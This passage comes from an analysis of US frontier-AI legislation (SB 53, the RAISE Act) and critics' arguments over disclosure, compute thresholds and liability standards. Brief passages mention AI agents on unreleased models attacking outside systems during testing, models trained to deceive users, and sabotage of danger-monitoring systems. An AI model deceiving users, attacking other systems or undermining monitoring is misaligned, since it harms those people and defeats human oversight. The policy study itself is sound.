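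When Ball reviewed RAISE, the bill still forbade the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He left this out when he wrote that RAISE mostly matched his outline of SB 53, apart from lacking that bill's audit and public computing cluster. The omission was serious because he had objected to SB 1047 partly on the ground that nobody knew what such a standard would mean. His praise fits the law Hochul later negotiated better than the bill he reviewed, so it is weak evidence that he had come to accept a reasonableness standard.

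In September Ball told Transformer that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of the month, which Newsom did. Ball doubted that the law would ease most people's concerns about AI, since he did not think mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more. But "that doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing", he added, especially while Congress had no coherent policy of its own. His endorsement was modest, and in the August post he had also said that he couldn't entirely see whom the bills would help.

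Ball was willing to build on the California law, however. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, written soon after Newsom signed it, he proposed a federal statute requiring companies that spend heavily on AI research to disclose how they test for and reduce frontier risks. Developers of widely used language models would also have to publish their specifications, which would restore one of the measures missing from SB 53. In return, states could not pass new AI laws on certain subjects for three years. Ball reasoned that frontier models could already give meaningful help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology, but that nobody knew when this would do harm or how bad the harm would be. He thought government instructions for reducing the risk would probably cause more problems than they solved, so companies should do the work themselves and tell the public how.

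By June 2026 Ball was more favorable. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he called the state laws on frontier safety "very well sculpted" and said the transparency language in SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, a similar Illinois bill, was remarkably alike. Hochul had signed the amendments to RAISE in March, so his comments apply to the current New York law. They cover the language the three states share, which does not include New York's power to add reporting duties by regulation. Ball also said he was still waiting to see how well the framework would work.

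His opinion of the risks had changed more than his opinion of disclosure. In 2025 he had found the risks "believable enough", and now he called them urgent and "clearly not fake anymore". He also counted Illinois' requirement for outside audits as a win for the private oversight he favored. Less than a year earlier, he had warned that such requirements might make safety protocols less substantive.

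Ball was about to join OpenAI, which is some reason to treat his argument with caution. Earlier that month, the company had published a blueprint for a federal framework that would codify the same three state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. But Ball had approved of SB 53 and RAISE the previous August, when OpenAI was asking Newsom to exempt companies that accepted European or federal commitments instead, so OpenAI moved towards his position on this question before he joined.

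His reason for taking the job also supports the 2024 argument. He was one of the best-informed outside analysts in the country, and SB 53 had been in force for almost six months, but he had still concluded that he could not think clearly about frontier companies, or do his best work on AI policy, without the information they hold.

### Whether companies would publish anyway

Ball and Kokotajlo wrote that governments could enact each of their measures or companies could adopt them voluntarily. A market-liberal reader could therefore accept their argument about missing knowledge and still oppose SB 53. Transformer noted that most of the companies SB 53 would cover already published safety policies and test summaries, though inconsistently. Ball has cited this existing practice as evidence that a mandate would place little burden on these companies, but it also suggests that a mandate would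 add little to what they already publish.

Market pressure can also encourage disclosure. If customers and investors treat silence as a bad sign, a company with a good record will want to publish it, and companies that stay silent will stand out. This works only if outsiders know there is something to disclose. They can see when a company releases a model without a safety report, but not when it trains a dangerous model in secret, the case that most troubled Ball and Kokotajlo.

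Kokotajlo had seen voluntary arrangements fail. He said that GPT-4 had been released to users in India in breach of its makers' own review procedure, and that they had told no one. Nobody was hurt, but a similar lapse with a more capable model could be serious. When he left OpenAI, the company also asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose equity he had already earned. He refused and spoke publicly about it. Hostile press coverage led OpenAI to change its policy and let him keep the equity. Publicity worked only because one employee was willing to give up what Labenz understood to be millions of dollars.

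The whistleblower measure is the hardest to replace with a company's promise. Some acquaintances had told Kokotajlo to sign the agreement and criticize OpenAI anyway, saying the company would never dare to sue. He thought many employees would report a danger only if the law clearly permitted it, partly from fear and partly because they want to obey the law.

Companies can evade a legal duty too. Labenz suggested that executives might push out likely whistleblowers or tell fewer employees what was happening. They might also stop writing model specifications and train on users' ratings instead, leaving them with no specification to publish. Ball replied that only about 250 people matter most at these companies, and that he was betting many of them had integrity and would be hard to replace. He doubted that companies would abandon their specifications, because making a model behave as intended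 is part of making a good product. Kokotajlo agreed that this was true for now. But he imagined a method for reading a model's reasoning that required three times as much computing, and expected that companies would then have to choose between safety and speed.

Ball's own complaint about a different law also weakens the claim that disclosure has little downside. Nevada forbids developers to claim that their chatbots can provide mental health care, and Ball called rules of that kind "a machine for converting honesty and candor" into legal liability. SB 53 could have a similar but milder effect, since it gives companies a motive to promise less in their frameworks.

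A disclosure mandate probably matters most for companies that would never publish voluntarily, or would stop when the news was bad. Ball's example was Safe Superintelligence, which intends to sell nothing until it has built a system far beyond human ability. He thought the public had an obvious interest in knowing how the company was handling the risks, and his federal proposal would cover it on the basis of its research spending. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover it, because a company with nothing to sell is likely to fall below the revenue threshold and has no release to report on.

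### Secrecy about unreleased models

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions from the secrecy of in-house development. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) argues that governments should regulate research and testing directly. It notes that the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face and other outside systems during testing in the summer of 2026 used unreleased models, so a law that takes effect at release would have come too late.

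Ball partly agrees. He expects companies to make their most consequential decisions before they release a model, when they choose how to use it internally and whether to let it improve its successors. But he fears that government involvement will increase the secrecy. In 2024 he told Labenz that regulation draws companies and national security officials together, and that a regulated OpenAI would have to adopt the government's position on China.

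In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a program to test AI models 30 days before release. The program was nominally voluntary, but its details were to be classified and intelligence agencies would largely run it. The administration then forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Fable, by imposing export controls with about 90 minutes' notice. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, Ball argued that the order had in effect made government approval compulsory before release, and that the withdrawal of Fable confirmed this. He attributed the decision on Fable to real concern about security, officials' lack of background in AI and political hostility to Anthropic, but couldn't determine how much each contributed.

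The Fable episode supports the claim that uninformed governments make poor decisions, if Ball's account is right. It also shows that publishing a fact does not ensure that the right people read or understand it. One of the administration's later justifications was that Anthropic had given a related model to a South Korean company with supposed links to China. Anthropic had announced weeks earlier that it was extending access to some foreign partners, and officials could have raised the matter then.

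Concern about secrecy is therefore an argument against both leaving companies alone and informing only the government. SB 53 is open to the second objection because developers give the state their summaries of the risks from internal use in confidence. This may help the state prepare for an emergency, but it does little about the imbalance Ball and Kokotajlo feared, in which only companies and a few officials know what is happening. Full publication is unrealistic because it could expose trade secrets or help attackers. To address this problem, Ball and Kokotajlo proposed announcing the capability while concealing the method, but California did not adopt their proposal.

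### If the disclosures are alarming

Information helps a lawmaker choose only if it could change the choice. Suppose that a safety rule would cost 20 units, that it would prevent a loss of 100 if frontier models are dangerous, and that there is a 10% chance they are. Without more information, the rule is not worth adopting, because it would save 10 on average and cost 20. If disclosure settled whether the models are dangerous, lawmakers could adopt the rule only if they are, for a net gain of 80 in that case and 8 on average. Disclosure would then be worth up to 8 units. It would be worth nothing as a guide to legislation for someone who would reject the rule whatever the disclosures showed.

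A critic who defends SB 53 as a source of missing knowledge should therefore be able to describe a finding that would justify a stronger rule. Ball and Kokotajlo name none in their article. Kokotajlo didn't need one, because he already wanted stronger rules. Ball can reply that disclosure has other uses. He thinks it improves the incentives of companies, employees and policymakers even if no law follows, and that an alarming report could prompt a private response. He told Labenz that merchants had developed insurance against the loss of ships and cargo, and that AI might need similar new private institutions. He also has a reason to demand strong evidence before accepting a binding rule. He told 80,000 Hours he worries that attempts to control AI will lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent.

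When the cyber risks became plain in 2026, Ball moved beyond disclosure. In *What Should Be Done*, he proposed an alternative to government approval of each model. According to SmarterX's summary, government-certified auditors would check whether each company followed its own published framework. This rule is stronger than any in SB 53, though companies would still decide what to put in their frameworks.

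Supporters of SB 53 tend to see it as a first stage. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which regulating early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people unprotected. On this view, the law exists partly to produce evidence for later policy, so using that evidence to tighten it would be a success. Ball had worried, among other things, that the law would be easy to tighten. The two views are compatible if the evidence really drives the change, but Ball suspected that legislators would want more laws whatever the evidence showed.

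The argument also assumes there will be time to act between the warning and the disaster. Kokotajlo compared AI development to rocket testing. Engineers can let an uncrewed prototype explode over a cleared area and learn from the wreckage, but they take far more care before putting people on board. He thought trial and error suited the models of 2024 but would become reckless near human-level AI, when a single failure might be impossible to reverse. Ball leaned towards thinking developers could muddle through, but admitted he didn't know.

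If Kokotajlo is right, legislatures may be too slow to require disclosure first and write rules later. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills normally take effect the following January. A faster law needs a two-thirds vote or some other special route. New York's legislature passed RAISE in June 2025, and the amended law will take effect more than eighteen months later.

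## Whether a law should cover models, uses or companies

A law on frontier AI can target models, uses or companies. A model-based law covers models with some technical property, such as the amount of computation used to train them. A use-based law covers what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, regardless of who built the system. An entity-based law covers companies with some feature, such as high revenue or research spending, and its duties can extend to anything risky the company does.

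Market liberals had usually preferred to regulate how AI models are used. Under such rules, developers can experiment without obtaining licenses or meeting technical standards, and a person who uses a model to commit fraud is liable for the fraud, as with any other tool. The August 2024 letter from R Street and its allies was based on this view.

However, "rules on use" can mean two different things. A state can punish people who do harm with AI, often under laws it already has. Or it can make every business that uses AI for certain purposes assess and document the risks beforehand. The signers of the letter wanted states to punish harm, but by 2025 many state legislators were proposing mandatory risk assessments. Ball had never wanted a general regulator of AI use. One of his objections to model-based regulation, in the 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*,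 was that the regulator's staff would gradually extend their reach to downstream uses.

### The case against rules on use

Ball and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (July 2025) that use-based rules can burden developers as heavily as rules on models, and often more heavily. The costs fall first on businesses considering AI, but developers lose customers when some of those businesses decide against adopting it.

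Ball and Ramakrishnan's example was HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025 and whose framework had appeared in at least a dozen other states. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments wherever AI made decisions that could materially affect a person's access to jobs, loans, insurance and similar things. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that posting a job advertisement on social media might have counted, because an algorithm chooses who sees it. They imagined a small business posting the advertisement, but by their own description the bill exempted small businesses that used AI, though the same reading would have applied to any larger employer.

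They also thought rules on use would miss the most worrying risks of frontier models. If training gives a model a tendency to deceive people, its users can rarely detect this and may be the victims.

The argument about paperwork is strong against HB 1709 but doesn't apply to the R Street signers' position, because punishing someone who attacks a power grid with a model's help doesn't require employers to do impact assessments. However, that approach works only after the attack, and only if the police can find the attacker.

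### Why training compute is a poor proxy

No research had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, the training-compute threshold in SB 1047. Most of the bill's supporters treated the number as a rough proxy for the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan did not object to proxies in general, which are common in law, but they thought this one was already failing.

Their main evidence was o1-mini, a much smaller version of OpenAI's o1. It outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below the threshold. A few months later its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. The pattern continued after they wrote. *AI software progress*, a list of work by the research group Epoch AI, includes a September 2025 analysis that found GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages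 of training a smaller model. The analysts did not expect GPT-6 to repeat this.

Part of the difficulty is that models like o1 can give better answers when they use more inference compute, the computation used to answer a question, even if the total computation used to train them stays the same.

The training total is itself open to dispute. When governments first adopted compute thresholds, about 99% of the computation went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By 2025 observers put the share of later training at 10% to 20%. Ball and Ramakrishnan listed questions that a legislature would have to answer:

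- Does the computation used to generate artificial training data count?
- If a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, does the lost work count?
- If a model goes on learning while customers use it, does all of that use count as training?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, does the law cover a successor that uses the design and stays below the threshold?

If two states counted training compute differently, a model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Companies near the threshold could also choose the counting method that kept them under it, and regulators would then have to inspect their training records. SB 53 settles part of this by including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in the total (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but its wording leaves unclear how to count artificial data or failed runs.

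A legislature could instead base the law's coverage on dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected that experts still disagree about how to measure these capabilities, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them, because finding one would bring the company under the law.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the research organization GovAI, calls training compute the most suitable measure available for selecting models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with capability, developers can count it early, and outsiders can verify it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* describes the threshold as an adjustable tripwire, with developers testing every model above it and the government raising it if they find nothing dangerous. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since a test burdens developers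 far less than a ban, but a poor answer to the objection that nobody would have had to test o1-mini.

### Coverage by company

Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed to cover companies, as American law often does in finance. They thought AI companies were more like banks than drug makers, since their systems change constantly and face new attacks after release. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker's later actions rarely make it riskier, so regulators can examine drugs product by product. But a bank's safe product can become dangerous overnight if the bank's internal processes fail.

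Some of the risks also don't come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a rival build powerful systems. An employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. A developer might set up hundreds of small models to work together, none of them large enough to meet a compute threshold.

Their sample wording covered any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. They estimated that five to ten American companies were at the frontier. That list changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it.

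A law that covers companies also does not need to specify when an altered model becomes a new one. A covered company could report regularly on any major capability it had found in any system.

The paper considers two objections. The first is that companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay under the spending threshold, but courts already have ways of treating related firms as one, and with so few companies involved the tactic would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the leaders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admitted that they had no very good answer to this, though they thought the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

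They deliberately left open what those rules should be. The possibilities ranged from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licenses of the nuclear industry, and they warned that they might disagree with each other about the details. They said only that "meaningful transparency requirements of some kind" were prudent. Someone could therefore accept the paper's whole argument about coverage and still support a law much stricter than SB 53.

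### How SB 53 combines the tests

SB 53 sets thresholds for both models and companies. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Affiliates' revenue counts towards that threshold, which makes the duties harder to avoid by splitting the company. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the revenue threshold in July 2025 to spare smaller startups. According to the committee (2025), legislators later raised it from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

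Ball called SB 53's approach entity-based regulation, but it is a hybrid that depends on both a company's models and its revenue. In an earlier paper, he and Ramakrishnan had mentioned a similar trigger, combining a 10^26 FLOP model with a minimum level of yearly spending, as a possible step towards coverage by company. SB 53 probably misses Safe Superintelligence because it uses revenue instead of spending.

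The act's main duties also remain tied to particular models. The safety framework must describe some company-wide matters, such as internal governance, but it applies to the developer's frontier models, and only those models need transparency reports. Late amendments excluded models below the compute threshold. If OpenAI released another model like o1-mini, the act might not require a report on it, even though OpenAI is a covered company.

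New York had tried to close this gap in the June 2025 version of RAISE, which covered some distilled models (smaller models that learn from the outputs of larger ones). Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that lawmakers dropped that provision when they adopted California's wording in March 2026.

### The drift of a fixed threshold

Better methods and data steadily reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, while the threshold in the statute stays the same. If the computation needed halves every *h* months, training a model as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP model will take 10^26 × 2^(−*t*/*h*) FLOP after *t* months.

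Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses a halving time of 16 months for the compute needed to reach a given capability. At that rate, matching a 10^26 FLOP model after four years would take an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP. The law would not cover the new model, though it is as capable as the old one. The further a model is above the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the longer it takes before a developer can match it with compute below the threshold. For a 3 × 10^26 FLOP model, this would take about 25 months.

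Sixteen months is slow by current estimates. In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, and gave an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table repeats the calculation with these rates.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Time to halve | FLOP needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
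| Reason Foundation | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 1.6 × 10^19 |

At the best-guess rate of progress, a model trained with less compute than the threshold will match the 3 × 10^26 FLOP model in under six months. Other estimates are slower or faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three that imply the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that it halves about every two months.

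The four-year figures in the lower rows are probably too small. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and noted that a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though their algorithms are not very different. Better data may explain much of the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers another explanation, that some improvements help more in larger training runs. In its experiments, the modern transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If so, a developer that shrinks its training run would lose part of the gain and might never get down to 10^22 FLOP. Even at Reason's slow rate, though, models fall outside the law within a few years.

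The newest models will mostly stay covered. The same paper cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP would use nearly 3 × 10^28 four years later. Models that reproduce older capabilities with less compute will escape coverage. This matters little if models are dangerous because they are ahead of everyone else's defenses, but it matters a great deal if a model that can help make a biological weapon today will still be able to do so in 2030, when many more companies could train one.

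A fixed compute threshold also comes to cover too many models as training gets cheaper. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) projects that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run will fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. Maldonado cites a forecast of roughly 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. SB 53's revenue test will exempt the smaller developers of these models from the heavier duties. It won't extend those duties to models below the compute threshold, because a developer has to meet both tests.

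Somebody therefore has to keep updating the threshold. The European Commission can change its threshold, currently 10^25 FLOP, without new legislation. California's Department of Technology will make yearly recommendations from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature enacts them.

### Chilson's objection to the revenue test

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute criticized SB 53's revenue threshold while the bill was before the legislature. In Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, he wrote that a 10^26 FLOP model "doesn’t become safer because a lean startup trained it". If legislators feared what such models could do, he saw no logic in exempting lower-revenue developers from the main duties.

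Chilson also pointed out that the test counts all revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. About 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024, and the act gives each of them a small reason not to build a frontier model. He conceded that nearly all would license one anyway, and he read the act as putting no duties on companies that customize someone else's model. One of his readers questioned this because the act's compute total includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning. The act's definition of a developer supports Chilson's reading. If a court agreed with the reader, a large bank that adapted an open model could count as a large frontier developer.

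Chilson also complained that thresholds distort growth. Companies just below a threshold have a reason to stay there, as they do under French rules that start at fifty employees, and large firms can pay exempt ones to do the regulated work. The incentive to stay small is probably weak at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Suppose the heavier duties cost $2 million a year and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. Holding its revenue at $500 million would benefit the company only if its revenue would otherwise be less than $510 million. Outsourcing is a more serious possibility, because SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates but not that of its customers.

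Chilson himself replied that the exemption keeps the law from protecting incumbents. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for companies of any size. In the example above, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a company at the revenue threshold and 10% for a startup with $20 million in revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted a high threshold for similar reasons. This is a good defense of the exemption as competition policy, but the exemption also means that some dangerous models will get less scrutiny. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. Chilson advised startups to plan for the exemption to shrink or disappear.

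### Whether coverage decided any verdict

There is little sign that the choice of threshold decided anyone's verdict. In April 2024, Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that companies generally want to cut computing costs, and that a compute threshold gives them another reason to reduce what the government is measuring. But he accepted reporting requirements for models at the frontier of computation in the same essay. He objected to using the number to trigger heavier regulation, and sixteen months later he approved of SB 53 although it used the same number. The revenue test may have made SB 53 more attractive to him, but he had been willing to accept reporting without one.

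Reason Foundation expected the definition to drift but still judged the act a better first step than SB 1047. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That argument doesn't depend on where the law sets its threshold. Chilson thought the act's costs exceeded its benefits for companies of every size, so changing the revenue threshold would not have won him over.

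The disagreement over whether to regulate development or use was more fundamental. The R Street signers considered a law that selects developers by revenue to be still a law on developers, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for covering companies instead of models gave them no reason to change their minds. Only the paper's claim that some dangers arise during training, when users can neither see nor prevent them, bears on their position. Anyone who thinks those dangers are imaginary will see no need for SB 53 at any threshold.

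## Official discretion and the ban on "unreasonable risk"

In 2025 Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, criticized RAISE and then praised SB 53. The two laws had so much in common that its assessments of them are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this dispute.

The first commentary, Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, appeared after the bill passed in June, while it awaited Hochul's decision. Its main complaint was that RAISE gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk. It argued that because the legislature had supplied no examples, metrics or probability thresholds, state officials would make nearly every important decision and legislators would have little further say.

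That autumn, after Newsom signed California's SB 53, Reason Foundation welcomed the act because it relied on disclosure and incident reporting. The act set no rigid technical requirements and did not require approval before release, so companies had room to experiment and the state could build rules around risks that had already appeared. Reason worried about the drifting definition of a frontier model and the possibility that quarterly filings would become "bureaucratic sludge", but it did not mention official discretion.

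The attorney general enforces the law in both states, so Reason cannot have objected simply to who would sue. But in New York the attorney general could also sue over failing to prevent an "unreasonable risk" or releasing a model despite one. Reason built its case against RAISE on that undefined standard, and its absence from SB 53 is the most likely reason Reason judged the two laws differently. The comparison is imperfect because RAISE also had higher fines, a shorter reporting deadline and a different test of coverage, and different people may have written the two commentaries.

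Reason overstated the attorney general's power. Under RAISE, the attorney general could have brought a civil action, but a court would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. The attorney general's discretion was in choosing whom to sue and on what legal theory. That discretion still matters because a company may change its plans to avoid a lawsuit it would probably win.

### Which bill the critics were reading

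Reason also got several facts wrong. It put the threshold for critical harm at serious injury to 100 million people, but the text in AGORA sets it at 100. It gave the fines as $5 million to $15 million, when the maximums are $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also described a mandatory yearly review by outsiders, though the text requires no outside review.

Some of these errors probably come from an older version of the bill. According to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), the mid-May version provided for audits and fines of 5% to 15% of a developer's computing costs. For a developer that had spent $100 million on computing, the fine would be $5 million to $15 million.

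Two other critiques raise the same problem. On May 12, R Street, TechFreedom and Neil Chilson joined six industry groups in a letter to legislative leaders, *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (R Street Institute, 2025). Chilson signed as an individual, and the letter listed his Abundance Institute post only for identification. *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (Frazier, 2025), the most detailed market-liberal critique of the bill, followed on June 3. The table matches the critics to the three Senate versions. Its dates come from BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), and its middle column is based on the text on the New York State Senate's site.

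| | March 27 version | June 3 version | June 10 version (passed June 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on release at "unreasonable risk" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fines for safety violations | 5–15% of computing cost | $10 million, then $30 million | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Fine for retaliating against staff | $10,000 per employee | $10,000 per employee | None |
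| Critics | R Street and other signers | Frazier | Reason Foundation, with some outdated details |

All three versions contained the release ban, so an argument against it in May or early June applied equally to the bill that passed.

### The case against a reasonableness standard

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, from standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Drivers can know the speed limit before they set out, but they may learn what speed was reasonable only when a court decides after a crash. Market liberals generally prefer rules, because people can plan around them and officials have less room to favor or punish particular companies.

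Frazier first objected that RAISE did not give developers enough notice of what it required. A developer had to write a protocol containing "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately" reduce the risk of critical harm, but researchers and companies had proposed many such protections without agreeing on any. He also could not see how a developer would show before release that a model was not unreasonably risky, when it might have unexpected abilities and interact unpredictably with other models. He expected companies to protect themselves with ever longer test reports, which might amount to "accountability theatre", and he thought the result could be a "liability lottery".

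RAISE also gave courts less help than SB 1047 had, because it listed no factors for them to weigh.

A fuller definition might not have helped much, though. American courts often judge negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million and would remove a risk of $1 billion in damage. Leaving it out is unreasonable if the chance of that damage is above 0.2%. If one expert puts the chance at 0.01%, for an expected loss of $100,000, and another puts it at 1%, or $10 million, they can both apply the test correctly and reach opposite answers. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well, so even the numerical threshold that Reason wanted would have left developers unsure whether they had met it.

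Frazier's second worry was that a short-staffed attorney general might enforce the law selectively, pursuing the smallest labs, which have weaker compliance departments, and avoiding large ones with excellent lawyers. He pointed out that California's privacy agency had missed its deadlines for writing rules, and quoted a European Parliament adviser who doubted that governments in budget crises would pay for AI regulation.

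These examples suggest that enforcement would be limited, but they don't show that it would target small companies. RAISE covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation. An attorney general may also prefer a famous defendant, as California's did in suing OpenAI in November 2026. That suit rests on older state laws that are about as open-ended as "unreasonable risk", so California developers still face general standards, though not under SB 53.

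Frazier made the related argument that a rich lab could treat a $10 million fine as a cost of doing business, while for a smaller one it might be "an existential event". This is plausible for rich labs but less so for smaller ones, because the maximum fine for a first violation was under a tenth of what any covered developer had already spent on computation. An injunction against releasing its only model would have been a greater threat to a smaller lab.

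Frazier's third worry was that the first courts to interpret RAISE might misunderstand the technology. He had clerked on the Montana Supreme Court and thought that state judges often lack training in technical subjects. Later courts might feel bound to follow the early rulings, which would turn safety practices that were still experimental in 2025 into law.

This is Frazier's best argument, and the small number of covered companies makes it stronger. Negligence law for cars grew out of thousands of cases, which gave courts many chances to correct a bad early decision. A law that covers perhaps ten developers might produce one or two cases in a decade. A legislature could override a mistaken ruling, but only if it noticed the mistake and found time to act.

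### The coalition's objection was a different one

In the letter they signed, R Street, TechFreedom and Chilson objected to any regime that puts duties on developers before release, and to holding developers responsible for what other people do with their models. They wanted New York to target specific misuse instead, as R Street had wanted California to do in 2024. The letter does not use the words "unreasonable risk".

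Several of the signers' objections no longer applied by the time the bill passed. Legislators had dropped the yearly audits and the fines based on computing costs. The signers also complained that fines rose with a company's headcount, but they seem to have misread the bill. The fine of $10,000 per employee was for retaliation, so it would have grown with the number of whistleblowers a company punished, not with its total staff. That provision was also gone by June 10. The signers also warned that developers might need official approval before releasing or updating a model, but the June 3 and June 10 versions didn't require it. Developers would have assessed the risk themselves and been held accountable for that assessment afterwards.

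The complaint about misuse partly applied to the final bill. In the June 3 version, a developer was responsible for harm done by someone else if its activities had made that harm "substantially easier or more likely". A week later, legislators replaced this with the much stricter "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" conditions. They also added a requirement that better design, security or safety protocols could have prevented or reduced the harm.

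The signers compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for every accident. *The Wrong Fix*, from the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, makes almost the same comparison, with Ford held responsible for a criminal who drives one of its trucks to the scene of a crime. Neither comparison fits the bill that passed. Courts can hold carmakers liable for an unreasonably dangerous design, though not for every accident, and RAISE would have put AI developers in a roughly similar position.

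The signers also asked why the bill exempted Empire AI, a New York research computing project, if models were inherently dangerous. The final bill still exempted academic research at accredited colleges and universities, so the question was still fair. But a safety advocate could answer it by calling for the exemption to be removed.

The letter's objection therefore differs from Frazier's and Reason's. A legislature could answer the vagueness objection by deleting or defining a phrase, but it could satisfy R Street and its allies only by leaving developers alone until somebody misused a model. Some of the letter's signers did call the bill vague after it passed, but they were trade associations. NetChoice asked Hochul for a veto partly because of the bill's "vague standards", and the Computer & Communications Industry Association's site, Project DISCO, published a complaint that the bill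 gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard.

### Salib's reply

Two weeks after Frazier's article appeared in Lawfare, the same publication ran a reply, *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (Salib, 2025). Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is skeptical of AI regulation in general, but he was puzzled that writers he admired kept accepting the need for laws against AI catastrophes and then opposing each actual bill. His examples were Frazier on RAISE, and Ball and Rozenshtein on SB 1047.

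Salib argued that their criticisms, which he did not call false, "tip easily into fully general objections" that would count against any law. Every statute contains some vague terms. Every regulator is short of resources and may choose its cases badly, and any fixed fine burdens a small company more than a large one. Someone who accepts other laws with these defects needs a further reason to reject this one.

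He then argued that a standard has an advantage when nobody yet knows the best precautions. A legislature that writes a rule has to pick the precaution itself, and if it picks badly, companies must spend money on the wrong thing until the law is changed. A standard lets the required precaution change as knowledge improves. For example, a list of mandatory tests drawn up in 2023 would probably have dealt mostly with the text a chatbot could produce, but by 2026 the serious incidents involved AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

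Salib also thought the critics had overlooked how far the bills already met their concerns. Neither RAISE nor SB 1047 prescribed particular safety measures, so companies could choose from thousands of possible measures and pick those that least harmed innovation. RAISE capped fines and did not let private parties sue, and few startups would ever spend $100 million on training. The sponsors of SB 1047 had also responded to complaints about vagueness, for example by excluding harm from information available elsewhere.

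Last, he compared the bills with the likely alternatives. He expected the average AI bill to be far worse, and thought defeating a decent one would lead to a worse law or none. In his view, rejecting RAISE made sense only if a critic could describe a better law and had reason to believe Congress would pass it. He conceded that someone could perhaps define "unreasonable" in a way that cut compliance costs and prevented evasion, but nobody was offering such a bill.

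His claim about choice needs a qualification. Companies would have chosen their own precautions under RAISE, but a court could later have found those precautions inadequate, which is what Frazier feared. Even Mowshowitz (2025), who supported the bill, read it this way. He noted in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that a developer could write a protocol saying it ran no tests and published its weights anyway, but the attorney general might then sue it for failing to take appropriate steps, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

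### How much of the reply survives SB 53

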